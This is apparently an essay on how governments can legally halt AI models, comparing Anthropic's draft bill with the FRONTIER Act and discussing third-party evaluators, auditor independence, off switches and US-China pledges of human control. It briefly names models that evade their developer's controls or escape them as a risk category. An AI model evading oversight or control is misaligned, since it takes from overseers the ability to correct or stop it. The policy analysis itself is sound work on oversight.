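A legislature can give the government legal power to stop an AI system, but the wording of the law determines how much officials must know before they can use that power. In October 2026 Politico published a draft US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model.

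*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the bill. On Calvin's reading, Commerce would also have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer. Officials would need several kinds of knowledge to win such a case, and the company they wanted to stop would hold most of it.

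| What officials would have to know | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can do the dangerous thing | The developer and its evaluator, after testing |
| How many people it could harm | Specialists in biology or infrastructure, some of them in government |
| Whether the danger is imminent | Whoever can see how people use the model, which is mainly the developer |
| Whether a lesser measure would work | The developer's engineers |
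| What a halt would cost | The developer and its customers |

The draft includes a way to get some of this knowledge to officials. Independent evaluators would assess each company periodically and would have to report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, took four weeks over a pilot assessment of four companies early in 2026. If an assessment of that length found a danger on its first day, a good evaluator would report it immediately, but one that waited for the deadline would tell Commerce 31 days later. Commerce would then have to write its case and persuade a judge.

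Imminence is even harder to prove because officials would have no earlier disaster to cite. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that none of the incidents AI companies recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. Suppose officials think a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within a year. That is 200 expected deaths, four times the bill's threshold. But there is a 98% chance that nothing will happen, so a judge might reasonably doubt that the danger is imminent.

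An overseer who can't tell which proposals are bad can normally still refuse them all. A government loses this option if it must prove that a model is dangerous before vetoing it, because it then has to let the model run when it doesn't know.

The rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, sets almost the same threshold of harm but lets the government act before it has the full case. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Officials who suspected a danger would therefore have about six weeks to find out whether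 they were right.

Anthropic's draft reflects a reasonable fear that a government might stop models for bad reasons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but accepts that limits on emergency powers might make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. The government has already used cruder powers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June, and that the company restored it on 1 July. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes a September post in which President Trump wrote that the only guardrails AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART" president. An incompetent or vindictive government with an easy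 veto could block a safe model as readily as a dangerous one.

Anthropic has since agreed to change the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", in a statement Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also promised to reconsider the thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, since some AI accidents may be irreversible. For a government that understands little about the models, a short halt followed by a demand for proof seems the better design. The developer would lose several weeks of business if the halt were a mistake, but it could recover from that loss.

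### Borrowed competence

Six weeks to examine a model are useful only if the government has someone who can do it. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the budget of the US government's own AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Officials therefore have to rely on outside evaluators for much of their expertise, and those evaluators depend on the companies for access.

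That access has grown quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

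The companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report on how a model helps with biological weapons shouldn't teach readers to make them. But redactions can also hide the evidence outsiders would need to challenge an evaluator's conclusions.

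METR handles this partly by disclosing what it has seen. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, draws on a version with five passages missing from the public one, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In its report on the four companies, METR also states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes. These statements help, but a legislator has to take METR's word for them.

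The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power and independence. Bank examiners work for the state and can demand documents by law, while METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. A company that disliked its evaluator's findings might invite a different one next time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Under Anthropic's draft bill, companies could likewise pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register but wouldn't need a licence. Bullock expects that without licensing they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. iXBT reports in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026)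 that Anthropic is now working on measures against this.

An Illinois law of July 2026 is the first state law to require large AI developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act would override the Illinois audit rules before they took effect and replace them with assessments of the largest developers by licensed evaluators. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on whether those evaluators were independent of the industry.

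An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that auditors' independence can make a large difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, with a reformed one. Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. False reports that a factory met the pollution limit fell by 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Kornbluh reports that a bill in Congress, proposed by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, would adopt part of this idea by having the government assign the testers.

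Rechecking worked in Gujarat because a second person with the right instrument could measure the same chimney. Many of the instruments for AI are missing, and without a reliable test even an independent auditor can give only an honest opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the third-party audits and severe-risk tests in a blueprint for federal AI rules rely on methods that don't yet exist.

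A government could still check its evaluators without matching their expertise. It could pay a national laboratory to train a model with a known hidden fault, give the model to several evaluators and see which of them found it. This would apply the welfare office's seeded-error test to the evaluators themselves. It would expose evaluators who were careless or too eager to please, but it would not show whether they missed kinds of fault that the laboratory hadn't thought of.

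### When refusing costs too much

Even a government with excellent evaluators may be unable to act on their advice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone deciding to give up control. Companies that rely on AI for decisions outpace those that don't, so the rest have to follow. AI speeds up business until people need more AI to keep up. Eventually essential services can't run without AI systems, and people have lost the skills to take over. As the paper puts it, "The cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". It predicts the same for armies, because a force that gave up its AI would be weaker than its rivals.

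The more it costs to switch a system off, the more certain an overseer must be that something is wrong before doing so. Suppose a welfare ministry hears that its payment system may contain a flaw that would cause 500 million euros of damage. Experts need 20 days to find out, and the system must be off while they look. In the system's first year, clerks can take over most of the work, and each day without it costs 1 million euros. Switching it off costs 20 million, so it is worth doing if the chance of a flaw is above 4%. Ten years later the clerks have gone, and each day costs 10 million. The ministry should now switch the system off only if the chance of a flaw is above 40%. It has the same legal power as before, but the chance of a flaw must be ten times higher to justify using that power, and the ministry probably has fewer people who could estimate that chance.

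The US government has shown that it can still refuse a supplier it relies on. Raul (2026) recounts in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that the American military used Anthropic's technology for missions in Venezuela and Iran, and that the administration then tried to bar every federal agency and contractor from doing business with it. Raul, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, considers the ban unlawful. The ban suggests that the government didn't yet see Anthropic as irreplaceable, perhaps because other companies sold similar models. A government that wanted to stop using AI altogether would have no such substitute.

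Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison is less bleak than they suggest. A government can still fine a grid's operator, change its management and order repairs, because many engineers understand grids and can tell regulators what to order. A state that depends on a system can live without the option of shutting it down, but it is in serious trouble if it also loses the competence to use these other controls.

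Kornbluh describes a proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require the biggest AI companies to maintain a way of shutting down their most powerful models. A report for California's governor proposes making companies prove that their off switch works. A working switch would be a useful safeguard against a model that escaped its developer's control. It wouldn't help a ministry that couldn't do without the model because it had no other supplier and no staff to run the service by hand.

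Kornbluh also suggests default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. Such defaults suit a government that understands little, because they make delay expensive for the industry. If no model could go on sale until regulators had published a safety standard, AI companies would have a strong reason to help write it, but helping would also give them more influence over its contents.

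### What "human control" leaves open

The American and Chinese governments both endorsed some form of human control over AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. Yet Kornbluh reports that Trump also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

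The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) points out that neither government included this agreement in its written statements. What President Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 was narrower, but it specified which decision humans should control, the decision to use nuclear weapons.

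The accounts from Shenzhen don't specify who should be in control, what those people must understand or how much time they should have. They also don't specify whether control means approving each action, setting the aims or being able to switch a system off. Neither government has explained how the other could check that it was keeping its word. An analyst who confirms a target in 20 seconds has taken part in a military decision, and a minister who signs a budget rule that nobody in the ministry understands has, on paper, kept the system under human control.
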